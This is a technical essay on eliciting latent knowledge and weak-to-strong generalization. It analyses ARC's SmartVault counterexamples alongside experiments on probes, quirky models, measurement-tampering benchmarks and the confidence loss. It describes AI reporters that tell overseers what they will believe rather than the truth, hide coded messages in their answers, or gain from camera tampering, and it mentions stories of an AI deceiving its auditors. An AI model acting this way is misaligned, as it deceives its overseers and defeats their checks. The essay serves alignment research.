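Held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of error as the weak labels used for training. Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time. A student that always gives the true answer agrees with 70% of the held-out labels, while a perfect supervisor simulator agrees with all of them. Someone who stops training at the highest agreement would choose the simulator. Checking a student against held-out weak labels can therefore show that it has memorized individual examples, but not that it has learned the supervisor's pattern of mistakes.

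If early stopping is a complexity penalty, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, it should favor whatever a student can learn with little change to its weights. Stopping on true labels helped because, in many of these runs, the student first came closer to the truth and only later to the supervisor's errors. The true answers therefore seem to have been simpler to learn, as the builder hoped. ARC's counterexample depends on translation being more complex than simulation, which doesn't appear to have been the case here.

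### Larger students copied fewer errors

In ARC's counterexample, the length of the simulator depends on the human and the length of the translator depends on the predictor. One could test this by keeping the supervisor fixed and making the student larger. The simulator should then become shorter relative to the translator, and the student should copy more of the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues were surprised to find the reverse, that larger students copied fewer errors. Agreement with the supervisor fell as students got larger on all three kinds of task. On the language tasks, the trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when the researchers measured the students' loss instead of their accuracy. They cite earlier work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which also found that models have surprising difficulty fitting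 each other's predictions.

Overfitting to the weak labels during training was nonetheless worst when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Both findings can hold because the first concerns how many errors the student has copied by the end, and the second how much accuracy it has lost since its best point. A large student with a very weak supervisor can become much more accurate than that supervisor, so it has more accuracy to lose. It can lose some and still copy fewer errors than a small student.

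The chess experiments show that a student can copy fewer of its supervisor's errors and still give wrong answers. Larger students agreed less with a given supervisor, yet they recovered less of the performance gap. When a question has only two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong label must be right, but a chess position usually has dozens of legal moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play another bad one. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. ARC's choice between a translator and a simulator doesn't cover students that are neither, as larger students sometimes were.

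The trend probably doesn't refute the counterexample, because the experiment didn't meet the counterexample's conditions. One condition is that translation gets longer as the model grows, but it probably got shorter over the range of sizes that Burns and colleagues tested. They compared fine-tuning with prompting, which gives the model a description of the task and perhaps five worked examples without changing its weights. Prompting worked poorly for most models but improved greatly with size, and for the largest it was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. If five examples are enough to get the right answers out of a model, the path from its internal representations to human concepts can't be very long. These models learned from human text, and the tasks concerned things people write about, so a large model would represent such things more clearly than a small one.

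Christiano and colleagues allow for this possibility. They think language models may mostly use the same concepts as humans, but could become *less* comprehensible as they reach and surpass human abilities. Translation might then get shorter as a model approaches human level and longer as it moves beyond. A test that included only models below human level would show the shortening but miss the later lengthening.

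Another condition is that simulating the supervisor adds little complexity or computing time. In ARC's scenario the supervisor is a person, and a predictor that has learned about the world has to know a good deal about people. Christiano and colleagues say in an appendix that a reporter sharing parameters with the predictor could reuse the predictor's model of human behavior instead of building its own, which seems almost inevitable to them if the two train together. A weak-to-strong student has no such model of its supervisor to reuse, and would have to learn the supervisor's errors from the labels alone.

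ARC chose not to focus on this reuse. Even if developers prevented it, a reporter could still simulate humans on its own, and that might still be simpler than honest translation. But the reuse matters a lot for weak-to-strong research, because it suggests that replacing the small supervisor with a human could reverse the trend even if the student stayed the same size.

The result does count against the simpler claim that size alone makes students more likely to simulate their supervisors, because larger students were no more likely to do so across the sizes tested. A fairer test of the counterexample would keep the supervisor easy to predict while making the student's representations less like the supervisor's. The Game of Life would be a convenient setting. Researchers could train predictors on the grid, have a supervisor label objects from the counts alone, and make the objects larger until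 the counterexample predicts that the student will simulate the supervisor.

### Theories of why students don't fit the errors

Theorists have tried to explain why students fail to fit weak errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to what they call its misfit. This is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. They consider students that predict a number, and prove that under certain conditions

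student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and training takes the student to the point closest to the supervisor among those it can reach. If the reachable points form a flat surface that includes the truth, then the supervisor, the student and the truth form a right triangle with the right angle at the student. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth therefore equals the student's squared distance from the truth plus the squared distance between student and supervisor. If the reachable points form a set that is merely convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and includes the truth, the supervisor's squared distance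 from the truth is at least that sum.

This agrees with ARC's worry. A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly has zero misfit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. But the theorem doesn't explain why larger students copied fewer errors, since greater capacity usually reduces misfit. For the theorem to account for this, the larger model's representations would have to make the supervisor's mistakes harder to express while keeping the truth easy to express.

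Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) describe how that could happen in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Suppose that most wrongly labeled examples have close neighbors with correct labels, and that the student tends to treat neighbors alike. To fit a wrong label, the student would have to get some of the correctly labeled neighbors wrong, so it does better to correct the mistake. A larger model may be better at recognizing which examples belong together. This only works for scattered mistakes. If the supervisor gets a whole neighborhood wrong, as a person fooled by a tampered camera would, the student has no correctly labeled neighbors to learn from.

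*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student trained only on its supervisor's labels can outperform the supervisor, and that early stopping makes this possible. Both are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and the student has many more units. Gradient descent first fits the patterns that the student's features represent most strongly, and fits weaker patterns more slowly. If much of the supervisor's error lies in the weaker patterns, training can stop before the student has learned that error. The result fits the accuracy curves that Burns and colleagues observed. It doesn't require the student to have any knowledge from pretraining, so accuracy can improve even when there is no latent knowledge to elicit.

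### Selection in reinforcement learning

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) addresses the related question of which of several strategies reinforcement learning will make more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less frequent. The framework applies to models that learn from rewards for their own outputs, whereas a weak-to-strong student learns from fixed labels, so it can't settle whether a complexity penalty favors translation. A similar analysis of supervised training would help answer that question.

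The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule in which a behavior gains weight in each training batch in proportion to how often it occurs times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose honest answers make up half of a model's outputs and have an advantage of 0.1, while simulation of the grader occurs 1% of the time and has an advantage of 0.5. Honest answers initially gain weight ten times as fast (0.05 against 0.005), even though simulation earns more reward. If simulation keeps its advantage, it can become common later. By analogy, a supervised student might learn the truth first because the student's representations already favor it, and learn the supervisor's errors later because doing so reduces the loss.

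*Physics of RL* studies reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of simply doing the task, using a mathematical toy model. In the toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, and enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability. A supervisor simulator might benefit from diversity for the same reason, since one good model of the supervisor would work for every task, while a translator needs new definitions for each new set of concepts. ARC proposed the reverse, training reporters on a single narrow question. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their students on one task at a time, so their results don't show whether a student trained on many tasks at once would copy more of its supervisor's errors.

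## Penalties on using late computation, and probes at earlier layers

ARC's next regularizer penalizes a reporter for the predictor's computation as well as its own. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, because no further computation is needed after that. The human simulator needs that footage, while the direct translator needs only the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing reporters that depend on "downstream" variables.

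### The cost of waiting for the footage

Under this proposal, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's activations (its internal numerical values) to read, and is penalized for all the computation that produced them. ARC compares this to attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a neural network and preferring the earlier ones. This penalty alone would favor a reporter that read only the raw inputs and then repeated the predictor's computation. ARC prevents this by also penalizing the reporter's own computing time. The penalty applies to each question separately, so a reporter can stop early on some questions and read further on others.

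ARC's pseudocode goes further and withholds the predictor's finished variables. The reporter receives the earlier footage, the actions and the random numbers the predictor used to generate one possible future. To learn about a later event, it has to recompute everything that leads up to that event.

Suppose the predictor simulates events in the order they happen. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the simulation reaches the theft. The human simulator cannot answer until the simulation shows whether the screen rips, because a person who saw the rip would realize what had happened.

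### The competent robber

The breaker replies that a reporter trained to finish quickly will stop at any argument that settles the answer. If each further variable takes a lot of computation, even a small chance of avoiding it justifies a long search for such an argument. Developers want the reporter to look for an argument that the diamond is really in the room, but it can often finish sooner if it also accepts an argument that the human will *believe* the diamond is there.

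ARC imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who is skilled enough to leave no clue. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the moment of tampering, it is already clear that the human won't believe anyone took the diamond, even though it is still unclear whether the robber will take it.

As an illustration, suppose the simulation has 100 steps, with the tampering at step 30 and the theft at step 60:

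| Reporter | Stops at step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 60 | The diamond is gone |
| Human simulator that waits for all the footage | 100 | The diamond is safe |
| Reporter that accepts either argument | 30 | The diamond is safe |

The penalty rules out the slow simulator but favors a faster reporter that makes the same mistake.

Training can produce the fast reporter only if its shortcut saves time on the training set, where every label is correct. This could happen if some robbers disable the camera but give up before taking the diamond. The human correctly says that the diamond is safe, and the fast reporter gets that answer at step 30. The shortcut becomes dangerous when the SmartVault searches for plans. As Christiano and colleagues note, the system's own actions might tamper with the camera in this way, because the reporter would catch any other kind of tampering.

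### Probes as early reporters

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations at one layer. It does almost no computation itself, so the layers below it do nearly all the computation behind its answer. Preferring probes at earlier layers therefore limits that computation, as ARC's penalty does, so the two match closely.

The main difference is that researchers usually choose one layer for a whole dataset, while ARC's reporter can stop at a different point for each question. A probe at a fixed layer can't take a different shortcut for each question, but researchers can still choose the wrong layer. Suppose the human's belief becomes readable at layer 10 and the truth at layer 20, and the two agree on every training question. A preference for early layers would then select a probe that reports the human's belief.

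Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can still recover the correct answer when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 13 = 38 and accepts 25 + 13 = 48. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks for words such as "not" and "never". The researchers built 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight base models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) on each, producing 96 quirky models.

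They trained probes at every layer on prompts with Alice's name, using correct labels, and tested them on prompts with Bob's. A probe could fit the training labels by tracking either the truth or the model's upcoming answer, and these differ on Bob's prompts.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. They then calculated a version of PGR from these scores. Its floor was a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and its ceiling was a probe trained to give the true answers on Alice's prompts.

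The best method, which compared the model's activations after each of the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap in this test, scoring 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A logistic regression probe recovered 81% in the first test and 68% in the second. On the harder test, the best method recovered 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% for science questions.

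These figures depend on the choice of layer. Probes on the earliest layers extracted little useful information, while those on middle layers usually still predicted the truth on Bob's prompts. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance. If the best layer scored 0.90 on held-out training questions and chance was 0.50, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule is similar to ARC's proposed penalty on using late computation.

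The later layers still contained information about the truth. When the researchers trained a final-layer probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. The probes that failed at the later layers could have used this information, but they had learned to use something else that fit their training labels. This is ARC's problem on a small scale, and preferring early layers helped as the builder hoped.

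However, the experiment may have favored probes at earlier layers. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned to answer differently for Bob. If Bob's errors are added to an existing ability to answer correctly, it isn't surprising that they appear in later layers.

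Johnston and colleagues mainly studied a different method, which flags prompts on which a model's activations look unusual. Mallen and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.95 for telling Bob's prompts from Alice's in this way. But as EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out, a detector could do this perfectly by noticing the name. When 16 names replaced each original one, detection got worse on most datasets. For Llama, average scores on subjects other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The names don't give the truth probes the same shortcut, because every question in their test set included Bob's name.

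### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a testbed much closer to the SmartVault. Its first dataset consists of short Python programs in which a vault initially holds a diamond. A protector and a robber each take several actions before the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents. Some programs make all three measurements look right after the diamond is gone.

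The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of missing diamonds. They used no labels for programs that might involve tampering and could rely only on labels from simple programs in which the measurements always matched the truth. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a program with a real diamond above one with faked measurements.

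Their best detector on this dataset scored 0.93. It learned to spot signs of tampering from programs where the measurements disagreed with each other, which works because clumsy tampering often fools some sensors but not others. ARC's robber would be harder to learn from, because a robber who acts only when success is certain leaves no failed attempts to train on.

The other datasets gave mixed results. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors instead. Probes trained only on the trustworthy stories scored well below 0.5 on the rest, so they tended to rank successful deceptions above real profits. In another, no technique beat the simplest baselines at spotting incorrect programs that pass their tests.

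Roger and colleagues designed their datasets so that models would work out the truth before predicting the measurements, as ARC's penalty assumes, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this. Their probes read the model's final representation, so the results don't show whether probes at an earlier layer would have done better. They found that replacing Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters barely affected the scores. The models apparently relied more on patterns in the data than on prior knowledge of code, which makes the 0.93 weaker evidence about latent knowledge.

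Events in some of the programs do follow ARC's order. In one example, by the time the robber takes the diamond, the vault's shine reading and text description are already fixed, and a rock as hard as a diamond is already inside. Anyone who has read the program only up to that point knows what the measurements will show, but not whether there will be a theft. But a model that reads the whole program before answering might work out the two facts in either order.

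Other approaches to tampering don't depend on this order. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* starts from the idea that good-looking footage has a different cause when it is faked, and looks for ways to detect that difference. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, consider labeled data in which a shortcut always matches the truth, as the human simulator's answers do in ARC's training set. They propose learning a set of concepts that fit the data instead of just one.

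### Newer models told to lie

More recent studies have looked for the layers at which a lie forms. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), signs of lying were strongest in layers 15 to 30 and minimal or negative in layers 0 to 10, even when the model later gave a dishonest answer. This fits the idea that a model recalls the truth first and then changes its answer, although the paper calls for tests on thousands more prompts.

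*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) is harder to interpret. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with instructions to be truthful, deceptive or neutral. Under all three, probes best predicted the model's upcoming answer at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, no later than halfway through either network. The paper concludes that the model preserves the facts up to that point and that later layers reverse the answer. But a model that obeys an instruction to lie about true-or-false statements always gives the opposite of the truth. A probe trained on its lies could detect the truth and reverse it, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the lie already exists at that layer.

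Reading a fact at some layer also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) returns to the same experiment to separate what a probe can read from what drives the model's behavior. Earlier, Mallen and colleagues had altered activations along the directions their probes found, and the effect on the model's answers was fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalized best. ARC's argument depends on the model using the fact, because it assumes that the predictor computes the truth as a step toward predicting the footage.

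We have some reason to expect this of language models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorized individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. But learning to predict text could also teach a model to represent what people believe, if statements that people find convincing tend to appear together.

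Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word from the model's activations. The model needs the word before it can describe it, so this result is weak evidence about cases where the model computes the human's belief before the hidden fact.

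### What the testbeds leave out

For the competent robber to defeat a probe, the supervisor's belief must become readable before the truth, and the two must agree on every training question. None of these experiments clearly meets both conditions:

| Testbed | What a bad probe would report | Does that come before the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | The model's coming answer | Apparently not |
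| Python vault | Whether the measurements will look good | In some programs, but the order of layers is unknown |
| Models told to lie | The model's coming answer | Apparently not |

The quirky models come closer than the table suggests. Checking a sentence for "not" should take less computation than working out what it implies, so Bob's answer may sometimes be available before the true one. But the probes were trained on Alice's labels, which contradict Bob's rule on many questions, so a probe that output Bob's answers would have done badly in training. An easy first test would be to retrain the probes using only questions on which Alice and Bob agree. Probes at early layers might then output Bob's answers.

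Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, could also provide evidence. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) traces sycophancy and lying to a shared circuit. However, the prompt in these tests often includes the user's opinion, so the model has it from the start, whereas the predictor in ARC's scenario has to infer what the human will believe.

A modified version of the Python vault could meet both conditions:

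1. *Make the truth slow to compute.* In each program, the opening lines fix every measurement the supervisor will see. A long chain of moves then determines whether the diamond stays in the vault. The model must also predict a final audit that the supervisor never sees and that depends on where the diamond really is. Otherwise, it would have no reason to keep track of the diamond once the measurements were fixed.
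2. *Check the order.* The researchers train two sets of probes at every layer, one on the diamond's true location and one on the supervisor's belief. Lengthening the chain of moves should make the truth readable only at later layers while leaving the belief where it was. If the belief doesn't become readable first, the experiment isn't a test of the counterexample.
3. *Train the reporter.* The training programs include some with tampering, but in those the diamond always stays in the vault, so the supervisor's labels are all correct. The reporter can stop at a different layer for each question and pays a fixed charge for every layer it uses.
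4. *Test it on successful thefts.* The researchers raise the charge gradually from zero and count how often the reporter says that a stolen diamond is safe.

For comparison, they would run the same test on programs in which the theft comes early and the tampering follows a long chain of moves. If ARC's analysis is right, a larger penalty should make the reporter more honest in these programs and less honest in those where the tampering comes first. If it made the reporter more honest in both, the most likely explanation would be that the supervisor's belief was harder for the reporter to use than the truth, even though a probe could read the belief earlier.

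## The auxiliary confidence loss and rewards for answers that differ from the supervisor's

ARC's penalties on complexity, computing time and late computation are all meant to discourage simulation. The auxiliary confidence loss instead reduces the penalty for contradicting the weak label when the student is confident in its own answer. Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language benchmarks with this loss, and later papers on weak-to-strong training often use it as a baseline.

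### The loss, term by term

On a yes-or-no question, the loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂_t)

where

- f is the probability that the student gives to "yes";
- f_w is the weak label, the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes";
- f̂_t is the student's own answer after hardening, which is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise;
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the student's own answer counts;
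- CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss. For a prediction f and a target y, it equals −y ln f − (1 − y) ln(1 − f).

Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms are equivalent to training on one blended target, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂_t. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student leans toward "yes" and α is 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85, so the student trains toward "yes" even though the weak label favors "no". The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where models have long been trained on their own confident predictions for unlabeled data.

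A fixed threshold of 0.5 would be risky because a student that began by leaning toward "yes" on every question would always get "yes" back as its own target. Burns and colleagues therefore set t separately for each batch of training examples, so that exactly half of the student's predictions lie above it. If a batch holds four questions and the student's probabilities for "yes" are 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the threshold falls between 0.60 and 0.70, and the two lower predictions become "no" even though the student leaned slightly toward "yes" on both.

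This brings in the outside information that about half of the true answers are "yes", which the researchers knew because they had balanced their benchmarks that way. They concede that the balancing is practical only for classification with few classes. It made little difference for most pairs of models but improved the results significantly in a few settings.

The weight α rises linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.5 for most students and 0.75 for the largest ones.

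### Large gains at wide gaps, small losses at narrow ones

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of these benchmarks, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse than with naive fine-tuning. The loss also didn't help, or reduced performance, on some benchmarks where the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student, and on some where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

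The confidence loss also reduced the late decline in accuracy seen in naive fine-tuning. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, stopping training when accuracy on the true labels, rather than the weak ones, peaked added about 15 points of PGR under naive fine-tuning but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

Student-supervisor agreement shows where the improvement came from. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the student also gives, and e the share of its errors that the student repeats. On yes-or-no questions,

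student accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − e)

agreement = a·r + (1 − a)·e

Subtracting agreement from the student's accuracy leaves (1 − a)(1 − 2e), so agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student answers 95% of those correctly. If the student also repeats 70% of the supervisor's errors, it is 75.5% accurate and agrees with the supervisor on 87.5% of questions. If it repeats only 40% of them, its accuracy rises to 84.5% and agreement falls to 78.5%.

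Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss significantly reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful settings, students agreed with the supervisor less often than they answered correctly, even though they had trained on its weak labels.

The same formulas suggest why the loss can do harm when the gap is narrow. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, e has to fall by 2.3 percentage points to make up for a one-point drop in r. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, e has to fall by 9 points. A student that freely contradicts a good supervisor will therefore soon introduce more errors than it corrects.

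### The simulator keeps its lead

The confidence loss does not make translation score better than simulation, at least when the supervisor's errors are predictable. In the earlier worked example, 30% of the hard labels were wrong. A translator that was 99% sure of every true answer had an average loss of 1.39 nats, and a simulator that was 99% sure of every label had a loss of 0.01. If we set t to 0.5 for simplicity, the confidence term is 0.01 nats for both, because both are 99% sure of their own answers. The only difference comes from the lower weight on the labels, which multiplies the simulator's advantage by 1 − α.

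A translator could also hedge, and the most favorable degree of confidence depends on α:

| α | Simulator's advantage over a 99% sure translator (nats) | Most favorable confidence for a translator | Simulator's advantage over that translator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive fine-tuning) | 1.38 | 70% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 85% | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 92.5% | 0.26 |

The advantage shrinks in both columns but never changes sign. It would reach zero only at α = 1, where the weak labels have no weight and the student trains only on its own predictions. In the selection condition, the confidence term shrinks the left side and adds nothing to the right.

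The confidence loss does improve how the translator compares with a student that always answers fifty-fifty. Under naive fine-tuning, that student's loss is 0.69 nats, half the confident translator's. At α = 0.5 the two losses are about equal, and at α = 0.75 the confident translator's is only 0.35 nats. The confidence loss therefore puts much less pressure on a student with confident, correct answers to become uncertain, but it doesn't favor those answers over the supervisor's.

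### Two self-confirming answers

If simulation still scores better, the gain from 25% to 80% needs another explanation. A single question can illustrate one. Suppose the supervisor answers incorrectly but is only 60% sure, so the weak label gives the true answer a probability of 0.4. Let α be 0.75 and t be 0.5.

If the student currently gives the true answer a probability above 0.5, its blended target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The target doesn't change while the student favors the true answer, so the student settles at 0.85. If the student starts below 0.5, its target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.10, and it settles at 90% confidence in the false answer for the same reason.

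The student's loss is 0.42 nats at the true answer and 0.33 at the false one. The false answer has the lower loss because the weak label supports it, but gradient descent only follows the slope from where the student starts, so the starting point determines which answer the student settles on. The ordinary loss has only one minimum, at 0.4, and every student that can fit the label ends up there.

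The warm-up matters here too. Training can sustain a student's preference for the true answer only once α exceeds one sixth, because below that the blended target is under 0.5 even if the student favors the truth. With a maximum of 0.75, α passes one sixth after about 4% of training. Until then, every student moves toward the supervisor's answer on this question, so the confidence term can preserve the true answer only in students that still favor it at that point.

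This treats the question as though the student could adjust its answer to it separately. In a real network, training on one question changes the answers to others, and the batch-median threshold makes the target depend on how the student ranks the whole batch. Still, the sketch fits the results fairly well:

- Large students gained most. They often know the answer before fine-tuning, as their good results from simple prompting showed, so they start on the right side more often.
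- Accuracy declined less late in training. Naively fine-tuned students often moved toward the truth first and toward the supervisor's errors later, and a term that reinforces the student's current answers would hold it at the earlier stage.
- Small students did slightly worse. They have more mistakes of their own to reinforce, including some that the weak labels would have corrected.

The method therefore relies on a student that already favors translation, and does not create that preference. This fits EleutherAI's Bayesian account of weak-to-strong generalization, in which the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth. The confidence loss gives the prior more weight whether or not it favors the truth.

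A model's prior can also favor things other than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods that draw answers out of a model with no labels, or with labels only for easy questions. Adding signs of sycophancy to a set of math problems lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while adding differences in grammatical tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The likely reason is that sycophancy is more salient to the model, and the methods pick up whatever is most salient.

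Human beliefs may be just as salient to a future model. If such a student initially favors the human's answer to the question above, the confidence loss would make it 90% sure of that false answer, whereas naive fine-tuning would leave it 60% sure.

### ARC's reward for variable answers

The closest ELK proposal came from a contest in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts the 197 proposals it received into families, one of which rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening.

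The camera can show exactly the same footage when the diamond is safe and when someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, but the direct translator doesn't. Developers might therefore reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or for answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. If the footage would leave a person 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter uses some arbitrary feature of the predictor's state to answer "safe" nine times in ten and "gone" once. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond. People are certain about the training questions, so the reporter doesn't randomize on those and gets them all right. If simulating a person is much simpler and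 faster than translating, a possibility the Alignment Research Center had already listed as a counterexample, it remains simpler and faster with a random seed added. The center gave the best proposals of this kind only an honorable mention.

The confidence term shares little with this strategy beyond the intuition that an honest answer should be free to depart from the expected one. The batch-median threshold is more similar, because it makes half of the student's own targets "yes" and half "no", which pushes the answers to vary as much as possible across a batch. But ARC wants answers to vary between situations that look the same to the human. If the supervisor's verdicts happen to split evenly, a student can get variation across a batch just by copying them.

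ARC's counterexample does not carry over, because the confidence loss does not reward randomness. Suppose the supervisor gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. One student always picks that answer and gives it a probability of 0.99. Another picks it 70% of the time, using its internal state as a random seed, and gives 0.99 to whichever answer it picks. Both have the same confidence term. On the weak labels, the consistent student has a loss of 1.39 nats and the random one 1.94. At α = 0.75, their totals are 0.35 and 0.49, so training would favor the consistent student. Unlike the confidence loss, a method that rewarded disagreement itself would be vulnerable to the random seed, because a student could earn the reward by contradicting the supervisor at random.

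Several contestants proposed a stronger version, which rewards useful answers. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, and the reporter is rewarded if they help. Noise is hard to use, so this defeats a reporter that simply varies its answers with a random seed. However, the reporter can hide a code in the phrasing of its answers, or in its answers to questions where people have no idea what is true. Contestants responded by restricting the format of the answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. To defeat those versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could still hide a code in its answers about some facts, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes for these proposals. Weak-to-strong training has no equivalent of the second AI, although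 a small model could fill that role.

A much simpler reporter than ARC's can defeat the confidence loss. If a student confidently predicts the supervisor's verdict, its hardened answer equals the weak label. The two terms of the loss then agree, and the student incurs no penalty. This requires that the student can easily predict the verdicts, that they split roughly evenly between "yes" and "no", and that the student does not start with a strong lean toward the truth. Under those conditions, the PGR under the confidence loss should fall toward zero along with the naive PGR, and the student should repeat nearly all of the supervisor's errors.

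### Tests with errors that students can copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how easily students could copy the supervisor's errors. The closest test of the prediction is the extreme case in which each prompt contained the supervisor's verdict:

| Average PGR | Original tasks | Verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

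The prediction holds up well on average. The advantage of the confidence loss over naive fine-tuning fell from about 0.6 to 0.044, which is indistinguishable from zero given the reported uncertainty of 0.108 on the confidence loss's PGR. On several tasks, however, students trained with the confidence loss improved on their supervisors even though the prompts contained the supervisors' answers. These may be the tasks on which the student already gave confident, correct answers. Recording its answers to the new prompts before training would test this.

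The experiment with linear classifiers, in which the supervisors used only some of the student's features, establishes the condition but doesn't test the confidence loss, because Burns and colleagues trained these students only with the ordinary loss. They did get good results from the confidence loss in separate early experiments with linear classifiers, but the supervisors there were classifiers on smaller models, and a student could not copy their errors perfectly.

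Repeating the feature experiment with the confidence loss would take very little computing power, and the two self-confirming answers suggest comparing two starting points. A classifier that starts with all its weights at zero initially favors neither answer. It would learn its predictions from the weak labels during the warm-up, and the confidence term would then reinforce those predictions, including the errors. A classifier first trained on a few correct labels should retain more correct predictions. If both classifiers improved on their supervisors by the same amount, the starting point would matter less than the calculation implies.

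In the experiment that kept the number of errors fixed and moved them around, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels on each of three benchmarks. One came from an actual weak model. For the others they took the correct labels and flipped some of them:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- where the ceiling model was least confident;
- where the ceiling model was most confident and right.

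Students trained on the real weak model's labels often improved at first, then got worse as they learned its errors. The confidence loss reduced this decline. Burns and colleagues also conclude that the loss can help even when the errors are easy to imitate, which counts against a strict form of the prediction. An easily imitated error is a problem only if the student learns to copy it before settling on its own answer.

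The last two sets in the list are the most informative for this purpose. If the strong model's starting point determines the outcome, the confidence loss should help most when the false labels fall on questions that the model confidently gets right, and least when they fall on questions where it is unsure. Naive fine-tuning does not protect confident answers in this way. The confidence loss should help little against random errors, which students already resist.

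### A replication on smaller models

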